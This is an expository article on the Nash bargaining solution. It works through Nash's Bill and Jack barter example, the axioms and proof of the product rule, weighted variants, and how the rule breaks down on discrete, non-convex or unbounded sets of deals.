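# The Nash bargaining solution and its limits when the set of deals is discrete or non-convex

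## Bargaining as a choice from a set of possible deals

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for picking one agreement out of all those that two or more parties could reach. For each possible agreement, the rule multiplies together the parties' gains compared with having no agreement, then picks the agreement with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in *The Bargaining Problem* (*Econometrica*, 1950) and proved that no other rule meets a short list of conditions that he thought a reasonable bargain should satisfy.

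Nash's proof covers only negotiations whose possible outcomes form a convex set, roughly one with no gaps or dents. Many negotiations do not meet this condition. For example, two heirs who must divide a house and a piano, and who will not sell either, have four possible agreements and nothing in between. Nash's own worked example was also of this kind until he added lotteries to it. His theorem does not apply to such cases as it stands, and economists and computer scientists disagree about what to do instead.

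### Bill and Jack

In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Their goods include a bat, a ball, a toy and a knife, the kind of things a schoolboy might own. Nash wrote the first version of the paper as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), neither his colleagues nor the journal's editor could persuade him to change these goods.

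| Good | Owner at the start | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are *utilities*, which measure how much each man wants each thing. Nash assumed for simplicity that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, so Bill's possessions are worth 12 to him at the start, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack.

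A *deal* is a complete agreement that the parties could sign, which here means a full list of who ends up with what. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, so he gains 5.

If the two men fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Their utilities in that case, 12 and 6, are the *disagreement point*. A party's *gain* from a deal is its utility from the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that either man can cause disagreement alone, whereas any deal needs both of them. The *Nash product* is the two gains multiplied together. For Nash's deal it is 12 × 5 = 60, which is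 higher than for any other allocation of the nine goods.

Each good can end up with either man, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible allocations. Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, counted 465 swaps in which both men hand something over. The other 47 are one-way gifts and the original allocation. A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other deal improves on it for one party without harming another. Among the allocations that leave neither man worse off than he started, only seven pairs of gains are Pareto optimal.

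| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Book, whip | Pen, toy, knife | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen, toy | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen | 2 | 8 | 16 |

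A deal is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no other deal is better for both men. This condition is slightly weaker than Pareto optimality and will be used later. If Bill hands over the box instead of the ball in Nash's deal, he gains 10 and Jack gains 5. The new deal is not Pareto optimal, because Nash's deal is better for Bill and no worse for Jack, but it is weakly Pareto optimal, because no deal gives both men more.

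Bill gives Jack the ball even though Bill values it at 2 and Jack at only 1. If Bill kept it, he would gain 2 more and Jack would gain 1 less, and the product of their gains would drop from 60 to 56. In effect, the ball is a clumsy form of payment between people who have no money. Nash was comparing whole packages, and Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, observed that the two men would never reach his deal by swapping one item for another with both better off at every step, because Jack has nothing to offer that he values less than the ball.

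### Where the numbers come from

Nash took his notion of utility from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who measured the strength of a person's preferences by her choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with three holidays. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

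The gamble has the same utility as Bangkok, and 3/4 is also the average of its two prizes weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. That is no coincidence, because the method of measurement builds it in. In general, if *p* is the probability of A and 1 − *p* the probability of B, then

u(*p*A + (1 − *p*)B) = *p* u(A) + (1 − *p*) u(B).

Bill's utilities also describe his preferences over gambles. He values the toy at 4 and the pen at 10, so, other things being equal, a 40 per cent chance of the pen is as good to him as the toy for certain.

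Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale fits all of a person's choices if her preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, she likes some gamble on A and C exactly as much as B. If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third prospect.

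Real people often break the last condition, although Nash assumed that bargainers meet it. In an example that goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33 per cent, $2,400 with probability 66 per cent and otherwise nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility scale of this kind can fit both preferences, because the second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options.

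Even for a consistent person, the scale has no natural zero or unit. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, then Bangkok is 4, still three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. If u describes a person's preferences, so does *a*u + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Nash used this freedom to set the utility of disagreement to zero for both parties, which turns utilities into gains, but the unit remains arbitrary. The numbers therefore give no basis for comparing two people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two travellers could make identical choices among all these gambles even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would consider it merely the least bad option.

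Helmedag calls Nash's deal between Bill and Jack Pareto-inferior because its gains add up to 17, while they would add up to 18 if Bill kept the ball. By the usual definition the deal is not Pareto-inferior, since Jack would lose a unit of utility if Bill kept the ball. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Tripling all of Jack's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged but gives Nash's deal the larger sum, 27 against 26. Nash's deal has the larger product either way (180 against 168 after the tripling). Helmedag's sums do make sense if the utilities are amounts of money, which is how he reads them. But then the remedy is for Bill to keep the ball and pay Jack, which he can't do because he has no money in Nash's example.

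### From scattered points to a polygon

Each deal can be shown as a point on a graph, with Bill's gain on the horizontal axis, Jack's on the vertical axis, and disagreement at the origin. The points make up the *feasible set*, which is all the pairs of utilities (or longer lists, if there are more parties) that the possible deals give the parties. For the nine goods, the 512 possible allocations form a scatter of only 126 points, because many allocations give the same pair of gains. For example, the whip, the bat and the hat are interchangeable for both men.

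Nash's own graph shows a solid polygon instead of separate dots because he allowed *lotteries*, which are agreements to let chance choose among deals with stated probabilities. If Bill and Jack toss a fair coin between two deals, each man's utility is the average of what the two deals would give him, so the coin toss lies halfway between the two dots. Other odds give the other points on the line between them. Lotteries over three deals fill in a triangle, and lotteries over all 512 fill in the *convex hull* of the dots, which is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them all.

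Adding lotteries can make a Pareto optimal deal no longer optimal. The sure deal with gains of 8 and 6 passed the test for Pareto optimality above. But suppose the men use Nash's deal with probability 1/3 and the deal with gains of 6 and 7 with probability 2/3. Bill's average gain is still 8, but Jack's is 6⅓, so the sure deal is no longer Pareto optimal. Nash's deal, which lies at a corner of the polygon, is still the solution because no lottery has a product of gains above 60. With other utilities, the best point can fall partway along an edge, and the parties would then have to agree to a lottery.

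A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Filled discs and triangles are convex. A crescent, a ring and a scatter of separate dots are not, because some segments between their points pass outside the set. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot agree whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the cinema. Their feasible set is convex only if they can settle the matter by a coin toss and each values the toss at the average of the two outings. These are separate assumptions, one about which agreements are available and the other about how people value risk.

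Nash also required the set of deals to be *compact*, meaning *closed* and *bounded*. A bounded set fits inside some large enough square, so no deal offers anyone unlimited utility. A closed set includes its own edges. A disc without its rim is not closed, and it has no outermost point to choose because one can always move a little further out from any point in it. In a compact set, the Nash product always reaches a highest value. Any finite set of points is closed and bounded, so the set of deals for the nine goods fails only the convexity requirement before lotteries are allowed.

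Many later authors add *free disposal*, the assumption that if the parties can reach some point, they can also reach any point that gives them less, down to the disagreement point. They call a set with this property *comprehensive*.

### What Nash asked, and what he assumed

Nash asked how much the chance to bargain should be worth to each party. Economists had long known the problem as bilateral monopoly, in which a single seller faces a single buyer. Nash's other examples were trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory covered such situations, but it gave a definite value only for two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash wanted a definite value for bargains from which both sides could gain.

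Nash idealised the bargaining problem in several ways. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, can accurately compare their own desires for different things, and are equally skilled at bargaining. Each knows the other's tastes completely, so Bill cannot hide how badly he wants the pen. Nash also considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, so Jack cannot threaten to break Bill's bat. Finally, he assumed that agreements are binding. In Kuhn and colleagues, the economist John Harsanyi describes enforceable agreements as the defining feature of cooperative games, the class to which Nash's bargaining problem belongs.

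How much these idealisations matter depends on what the answer is for. A *bargaining rule* is any rule that picks one or more points from every feasible set. Kıbrıs notes that it can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do, which is how Kıbrıs takes Nash, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make. Real bargainers bluff, and some are better at it than others, so a prediction that ignores this may be wrong, though an arbitrator could have good reason to ignore it. Nash's text fits both readings, since he writes of what rational people would agree to and also of "fair bargains".

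On either reading, the rule uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point. Two negotiations that share both count as the same problem, even if one is over toys and the other over tariffs, and some critics object to this. Nash also did not model the haggling, such as who makes the first offer or how long anyone can hold out. He set conditions on how the chosen point must relate to the feasible set, then worked out which point could meet them.

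## Nash's four conditions and the product rule

S denotes the feasible set, d = (d₁, d₂) the disagreement point, and f(S, d) the point that a bargaining rule picks. Nash required S to be convex and compact and to contain at least one point where both parties do better than at d. He also assumed that the rule picks exactly one point from every such set. He proved that only the product rule meets four conditions on f.

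### The conditions

Textbooks list four conditions, but Nash numbered only three, as assumptions 6 to 8 of his paper. The fourth, scale invariance, is built into his account of utility, which he drew from assumptions 1 to 5 about a single person's preferences.

Whatever point the rule picks must be *weakly Pareto optimal*:

if x and y are in S, and y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂, then f(S, d) ≠ x.

Nash's reason was that each person wants to get as much as possible out of the final bargain, so they would not settle on a deal if both preferred another. Kıbrıs, by contrast, requires full Pareto optimality. The proof needs only the weak form, but the point with the largest product also satisfies the strong form.

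*Symmetry* concerns sets that are their own mirror image, so that (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is. If S is like this and d₁ = d₂, then the parties must get the same amount:

f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).

Nash took the symmetry condition to express equal bargaining skill. Nothing in the description of a symmetric problem distinguishes one party from the other, so a rule that uses only the description has no ground for favouring either. The condition does not apply to asymmetric sets, so Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's of 5 do not violate it.

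*Scale invariance* means that a change in the unit or zero of someone's utility does not change the deal. If S′ and d′ result from replacing each party's utility xᵢ by aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, then

fᵢ(S′, d′) = aᵢ fᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ.

Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union during its accession. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, with zero for both if the talks fail, the product of the two utilities is largest at t = 1/2. Writing the Union's utility as 2(1 − t) doubles the product at every tariff, so it is still largest at t = 1/2. Nash's reason for treating the two versions alike was that they describe the same preferences. He remarked that the graph "is only determined up to changes of scale", but did not list this as an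 assumption about bargaining.

The last condition is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or *IIA*. If the rule picks some point from a large set T, and a smaller set S still contains that point, then the rule must pick it from S as well:

if S ⊆ T and f(T, d) is in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

If Jack's parents forbid him to trade his hat, every deal in which he gives it up is ruled out. Nash's deal leaves the hat with Jack, so under IIA it remains the solution.

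Nash admitted that this condition is more complicated than the others and gave an argument for it. Suppose two rational people would agree on x if all of T were open to them. Then they should also be willing to make a looser agreement to ignore everything outside S, since S contains x. That agreement puts them in the same position as two people who only ever had S, so those people should agree on x too. Kıbrıs has a simpler story, in which the parties agree on x, discover that some of the other deals were never available, and keep x because it still is. Kıbrıs also prefers the name "contraction independence", because critics dispute whether the missing deals are irrelevant. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the best-known rival to Nash's rule in 1975. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that their rule satisfies Nash's other three conditions, so the disagreement between the two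 rules is about IIA.

### The proof

The product rule meets all four conditions. A point that is better for both parties has a larger product. In a symmetric set, the mirror image of the best point has the same product, so a unique best point must lie on the diagonal, where the gains are equal. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and keeps their order the same. Removing points with smaller products does not change which point has the largest.

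Showing that no other rule meets the four conditions is harder. In the lecture notes *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) explains which conditions the proof uses for each kind of set. For symmetric sets, weak Pareto optimality and symmetry force the rule to pick the highest point on the diagonal. Scale invariance extends this result to sets that are symmetric apart from a stretch in one direction. For all other sets, the proof needs IIA.

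We can set the disagreement point at (0, 0), so that utilities are gains, and look for the largest product among points where neither party loses. We exclude other points because two losses would also multiply to a positive number. A maximum exists because the product is continuous and the set is compact. It is above zero because some deal benefits both parties.

There is only one best point because the set is convex. Suppose two different points, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), shared the largest product P. The point halfway between them would also be feasible, and its product would be

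P × (2 + r + 1/r) / 4, where r = x₁/y₁.

For any positive r other than 1, r + 1/r is more than 2, so the halfway point would have a product above P, which is impossible. For example, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, but their halfway point, (2.5, 2.5), has a product of 6.25.

We next change the units so that the best point becomes (1, 1). For Bill and Jack, we divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. Scale invariance means that a rule that picks (1, 1) in the new units must pick (12, 5) in the old ones, so we only need to show that the rule picks (1, 1).

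In the new units, no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. To see why, suppose there were such a point x, and move a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) towards it. Convexity makes the new point feasible, and its product is

1 + ε(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ε²(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

The middle term is positive. When ε is small enough, it outweighs the last term, whatever that term's sign, so the product is above 1. This contradicts the assumption that 1 is the largest product. The argument works even if the product at x is small. If (3, 0) were feasible, its product would be zero, but the point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (3, 0) is (1.2, 0.9), which has a product of 1.08. Bill and Jack's deals all stay within the limit of 2. The deal with gains of 14 and 4 becomes roughly (1.17, 0.8), which adds up to 1.97, and the one with gains of 6 and 7 becomes (0.5, 1.4), which adds up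 to 1.9.

So the whole feasible set lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and touches it at (1, 1). Because the set is bounded, Nash could draw a large square around it, with one side along this line and the diagonal u₁ = u₂ running through the middle. If the entire square were feasible, the rule would have to pick a point on the diagonal, because the square is symmetric. Every other point on the diagonal within the square is worse for both parties than (1, 1), so by weak Pareto optimality the rule would have to pick (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by IIA the rule must pick (1, 1) there too, which completes the proof.

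The square includes outcomes that Bill and Jack could never reach. The point (2, 0) represents a gain of 24 for Bill, but all of Jack's goods together are worth only 22 to Bill. The proof therefore solves an imaginary bargain over the whole square, then uses IIA to apply the solution to the actual one. It relies on convexity twice, to show that only one point maximizes the product and that all the feasible outcomes lie on one side of the line. Both steps can fail without convexity.

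In the rescaled units, the parties have equal gains at (1, 1), and no feasible point has a larger total. A point is the Nash solution exactly when some change of units gives it both properties, a description that Harsanyi proposed in 1959, according to de Clippel (2004) in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. But finding the right units requires knowing the solution, so the rate of 12 of Bill's units to 5 of Jack's is only a result of the calculation.

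### Individual rationality instead of Pareto optimality

Weak Pareto optimality is an assumption about the two parties jointly, since both must agree to abandon a wasteful deal. The economist Alvin Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) replaced it with an assumption about each party separately. Under Roth's version of *individual rationality*, both parties must get more than they would from disagreement. Neither assumption implies the other, because a Pareto optimal deal can leave someone worse off than no deal, and a deal that benefits both parties can still waste most of the possible gains.

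Roth showed that the waste disappears anyway once scale invariance and IIA hold. Filling in the feasible set by free disposal leaves its Pareto optimal points unchanged. Suppose the rule picked (2, 2) from the filled-in set even though (4, 2) was feasible. Halving the first party's utilities gives a smaller set inside the old one and moves (4, 2) to (2, 2), so (2, 2) is still available. IIA then requires the rule to pick (2, 2) again, but scale invariance requires it to pick (1, 2), the old choice with the first party's utility halved. This contradiction means the rule could not have picked (2, 2) from the filled-in set.

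The same argument excludes every other wasteful point, so the rule's choice from the filled-in set is Pareto optimal. It therefore belongs to the original set, and by IIA it is also the choice there. The rest of the proof is the same as Nash's.

The contradiction depends on both gains being above zero, since half of zero is zero. The usual, weaker definition of individual rationality requires only that nobody loses. Under that definition, a rule that always leaves the parties at the disagreement point would meet all the conditions, so, as Roth notes, one has to exclude it separately.

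I think this result makes Nash's theorem harder to attack through Pareto optimality but easier to attack through scale invariance or IIA, because more of the theorem now depends on those two conditions than in Nash's version. Someone who accepts that both parties gain something, but doubts that they always find an efficient deal, has to reject one of the two. Rejecting symmetry would not be enough, because Roth's argument for efficiency does not use it.

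### More parties and unequal weights

Nash's paper deals with two parties, but the theorem also holds for any number n, as Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, notes. The rule then maximises the product of all n gains,

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).

The proof barely changes for n parties. The best point becomes (1, 1, …, 1), and the line becomes a flat surface on which the coordinates add up to n. A deal still needs everyone's consent, so the model does not cover deals that two of three parties make without the third.

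Symmetry is the natural condition to drop when the parties are not equals. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which rules meet Nash's other conditions. They are the *weighted Nash solutions*, which maximise

(x₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^p₂

for some positive weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1. Equal weights give Nash's own rule. If Bill has a weight of 2/3 and Jack 1/3, the best deal is the one with gains of 14 and 4, in which Bill keeps the ball. If Jack has the larger weight, the best agreement is a lottery. They carry out Nash's deal but toss a coin for the knife, which gives average gains of 9 to Bill and 6 to Jack.

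Kalai also interpreted each party's weight as the number of copies of that party in the bargaining. Giving Bill twice Jack's weight has the same effect as applying Nash's ordinary rule to two copies of Bill and one of Jack. The same holds for any whole-number ratio of weights.

*Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) describes weighted solutions as the standard tool in economic models of job search, where a firm and a worker bargain over a wage. A take-it-or-leave-it wage offer from the firm is equivalent to giving the firm a weight of 1 and the worker a weight of 0. Economists usually call the weights "bargaining power". Nash's conditions do not determine them, so they have to come from somewhere else, such as a model of the haggling in which the more patient party has more weight.

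### How much each party is sure to get

The argument about the line also shows how badly a party can do under Nash's rule. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the parties' gains at the Nash solution and v₁, …, vₙ their gains at any other feasible point. Moving a small fraction ε of the way from u to v multiplies party i's gain by 1 + ε(vᵢ − uᵢ)/uᵢ, so it multiplies the product of all the gains by

1 + ε × [(v₁ − u₁)/u₁ + … + (vₙ − uₙ)/uₙ] + terms in ε² and higher powers.

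Convexity makes the new point feasible, so its product cannot be larger than the product at u. For small ε only the bracket matters, and it therefore cannot be positive. Each term in it is vᵢ/uᵢ − 1, which gives

v₁/u₁ + … + vₙ/uₙ ≤ n.

If the parties switch from the Nash solution to any other deal, their percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. If Bill and Jack switch to the deal with gains of 6 and 7, Bill loses 50 per cent and Jack gains only 40. If they switch to 14 and 4, Bill gains about 17 per cent and Jack loses 20. Engineers call this property *proportional fairness*, a term Kelly and colleagues coined in 1998. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) explains that on a convex set, only the Nash solution has this property.

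Now let v be the best feasible point for party i at which nobody else loses. None of the other ratios is negative, so vᵢ/uᵢ is at most n. Party i therefore gets at least 1/n of its best gain, or half if there are two parties. Bill gets 12, and his best gain is 18. Jack gets 5, and his best gain is 8.5, which he would get by trading only the pen for the book, whip, ball and bat and tossing a coin with Bill for the box. No larger fraction can be guaranteed in general, because when two people divide a sum of money that each values in proportion to the amount, each gets exactly half. With weights, the same calculation shows that party i gets at least the fraction pᵢ of its best gain.

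Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proposed a requirement of this kind, now known as *midpoint domination*. Roughly, nobody should do worse than if a coin toss decided who dictated the deal. The coin-toss comparison can be inexact because a dictator's favourite deal may also benefit the other party. In an example from de Clippel, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The first party would choose (2, 0) and the second (1, 1), so a coin toss between these is worth 1.5 to the first party. The Nash solution, (1, 1), gives that party only 1, which is half of its best gain but less than the coin toss is worth.

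The guarantee can replace symmetry, scale invariance and Pareto optimality, leaving IIA as the only one of Nash's four conditions still needed. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that Nash's rule is the only one with both midpoint domination and IIA. In Anbarci and Sun's version of the proof, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) replaces Nash's square. Each party's best gain in the triangle is 2, so each must get at least 1, and only (1, 1) allows this. By IIA, (1, 1) is then also the answer for the actual set.

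Without IIA, other rules also satisfy the guarantee. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, describe one that gives each party 1/n of its best gain and then divides whatever is left equally. Nash's rule can also be derived without IIA. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2002), in *A characterization of the Nash bargaining solution*, replace IIA with three other conditions. De Clippel needed only midpoint domination and one of these conditions, under mild assumptions about the shape of the set. That condition requires a rule that picks x to still pick x after the disagreement point moves part of the way towards x.

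### Unequal gains, smaller totals and false reports

Nash's rule equalises gains only in the special units of the proof. It also tends to give less to people who dislike risk. Suppose the candidate country in Kıbrıs's example has a utility of √t instead of t. It still prefers higher tariffs, but it would now accept a guaranteed tariff of 1/4 in place of an even gamble between 0 and 1. The Nash solution drops from a tariff of 1/2 to 1/3. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this happens generally: a party's utility under the rule rises when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a prediction, since a nervous bargainer may well concede more, but it is less obvious why an arbitrator should want it.

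The rule does not maximise the parties' total utility either. When their utilities share a unit, such as money or years of healthy life, a fair solution's shortfall can be measured as a fraction of the largest possible total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) introduced this measure in *The Price of Fairness* and showed that Nash's rule loses at most 8.6 per cent when two parties have the same best gain. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the figure to 6.7 per cent, which is the true worst case. A set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.27, 1) and (0, 1) nearly reaches this loss. Its largest total is 1.27, while the Nash solution, at about (0.5, 0.68), has a total of about 1.18.

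The loss can be much larger if one party has far more to gain than the other. If the possible deals lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 1), the Nash solution is (50, 0.5), for a total of 50.5 when the largest possible total is 100. With n parties, each gets at least 1/n of their best gain, so the total is always at least 1/n of the largest total they could reach without anyone losing. Two parties therefore never lose more than half of that total.

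The parties can also manipulate the rule by misreporting what they want, because an arbitrator would usually have to ask them. The table shows the tariff that results from different reports in Kıbrıs's example.

| | Union reports 1 − t | Union reports √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports t | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Candidate reports √t | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. Whatever the other side reports, the candidate does better in the top row and the Union does better in the left column. So both will claim to be indifferent to risk, even if neither is. Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that when the parties are dividing a single good, each does best to report the least risk-averse utility it can, and they end up with equal shares whatever their real attitudes to risk.

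With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer, and the best lie depends on what the other person reports. Sobel analysed this as a game between two people. When both report utilities that are weighted sums of the goods, the stable outcomes are essentially those of a competitive market in which each person starts with half of everything. This holds for a large class of bargaining rules, so the choice of rule may matter less than it seems when people report strategically.

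*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) shows that when voters divide a public budget among projects by maximising the product of their utilities, no voter can more than double her utility by lying if the utilities are concave. Concave roughly means that extra spending never becomes more valuable as the amount grows. Nor can any group lie in a way that more than doubles every member's utility. The proof for a single liar uses the inequality for the sum of ratios. The n voters' ratios of utility after the lie to utility under honest voting add up to at most n. Those of the n − 1 honest voters add up to at least (n − 1)e^(−1/(n − 1)), which is more than n − 2, so the liar's ratio is less than 2. No rule for this problem can be fair, efficient and free of any incentive to lie, even if voters only say which projects they approve of.

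## What fails when the set of deals is not convex, closed or bounded

### When no deal has the largest product

Nash's proof starts from the deal with the largest product of gains, and an unbounded set may not have one. Suppose Jack can gain at most 1 from any deal but Bill can gain any amount. For any deal, another gives Bill twice as much and Jack the same, so the product has no upper limit. This problem remains even if the set is closed and convex. If such a set is unbounded within the region where neither party loses, then from any deal in that region, some straight line continues forever inside the set. Along that line, at least one party's gain keeps growing and the other's never shrinks, so if the starting deal benefits both, the product grows without limit.

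An unbounded set that is not convex can have a largest product, but very different deals may tie for it. If the parties can reach every pair of gains with a product of at most 1, then (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1000, 0.001) all tie. Unboundedness causes no problem when it arises only because the parties could lose any amount, for instance by burning money, since the rule ignores deals in which someone loses.

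A set that is not closed can also lack a best deal. Suppose two people can have any gains that add up to less than 1. Gains of 0.49 each have a product of 0.2401, and gains of 0.499 each have one of about 0.249. The product can get as close to 1/4 as they like but never reach it, because that would take gains of exactly 1/2 each. For any deal in the set, another deal gives both people slightly more, so no rule can pick a deal that is even weakly Pareto optimal.

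In practice a missing edge is rarely serious, because the parties can agree on something very close to it. Money also comes in whole cents. If two people must share less than a dollar in whole cents, a largest product exists, but a split of 49 and 50 cents and a split of 50 and 49 both reach it. Ties like this can occur in any finite set.

### Gaps between deals and jumps in utility

A bargaining problem can be "discontinuous" because there are gaps between the deals, because someone's utility jumps, or because the outcome a rule selects jumps. One of these can occur without the others.

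The heirs with a house and a piano have gaps between their possible deals, but a largest product still exists because the number of deals is finite and their products can be compared one by one. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proves that on any set of positive utilities, convex or not, the product goes up if one party gets more and nobody gets less. The paper uses the product to score sets of solutions to an optimisation problem, where ties between outcomes don't matter, but they do matter to parties who have to sign one deal.

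This works only if the gains are positive. If the heirs had only the house, one would get it and the other would gain nothing, so every deal would have a product of zero, the same as no deal. Nash excluded such cases by assuming that some deal benefits both parties. This assumption can easily fail on a finite set, but it is mild on a convex one. If one deal benefits the first heir, another benefits the second, and neither hurts anyone, then the point halfway between them benefits both.

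A jump in one party's utility can leave the parties with no best deal. Suppose an investor and a founder are dividing a company, and both get zero utility if they fail to agree. The investor's utility is x, the share the investor receives. The founder's utility is 1 − x if x is below one half, because the founder then keeps control. If x is one half or more, the founder loses control and gets a utility of only 0.2(1 − x).

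| Investor's share | Investor's utility | Founder's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 49% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.2499 |
| 49.9% | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.249999 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.048 |

Below 50 per cent, slightly raising the investor's share always increases the product of the utilities. From 50 per cent upwards, the product never exceeds 0.05. So no share maximizes the product. The range of possible shares, from 0 to 100 per cent, is closed, but the set of utility pairs is not, because it contains pairs arbitrarily close to (0.5, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.5) itself.

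The jump rules out a best deal only because the founder's utility at exactly half the company takes the lower of the two values. If the founder kept control with exactly half, an even split would have a product of 1/4 and would be the best deal. A coin toss for the whole company would also supply the missing point, since it is worth 1/2 to each side. But lotteries don't help with the set of gains that add up to less than 1, because that set is already convex and lotteries add no new points to it.

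### Two offers that tie

In the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, computer programs bargain in scenarios called domains. The Nice-or-Die domain, used in 2011 and 2013, has only three possible offers. Tim Baarslag's thesis *What to Bid and When to Stop* describes one as fair but inefficient and the other two as selfish, because each of these gives one program a high utility and the other a very low one. The programs cannot learn from earlier meetings with the same opponent, so they cannot take turns winning. In the table, utilities range from 0 to 1,000, and disagreement is worth zero to both programs.

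| Offer | Gain to A | Gain to B | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 160 | 1,000 | 1,160 | 160,000 |
| Nice | 299 | 299 | 598 | 89,401 |
| A's favourite | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 | 160,000 |

The two selfish offers tie for the largest product, and changing the units cannot break the tie. The nice offer has a much smaller product and would have to give each program 400 to match them.

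A tiny change in preferences breaks the tie. If B's favourite offer were worth 1,001 to B, the product of the gains would be 160,160 and that offer would be the only best one. If A's favourite were worth 1,001 to A instead, A's favourite would win. A 0.1% difference in one number therefore determines which program gets about 1,000 and which gets 160. If the programs could use lotteries, the same difference would change each one's average gain by less than one unit.

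Near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties, because nobody can measure preferences to within a tenth of one per cent. Near ties also reward dishonesty. If the arbitrator has to ask the programs for their utilities, a program could gain 840 units by exaggerating by one. On a convex set, the Nash solution moves smoothly, so a very small lie has only a small effect.

Nash wanted the value of a game to "depend continuously" on the numbers that describe it. Ok and Zhou (1999) proved in *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems* that a rule that always picks a single point cannot be both continuous and fully Pareto optimal on all compact sets with free disposal, convex or not.

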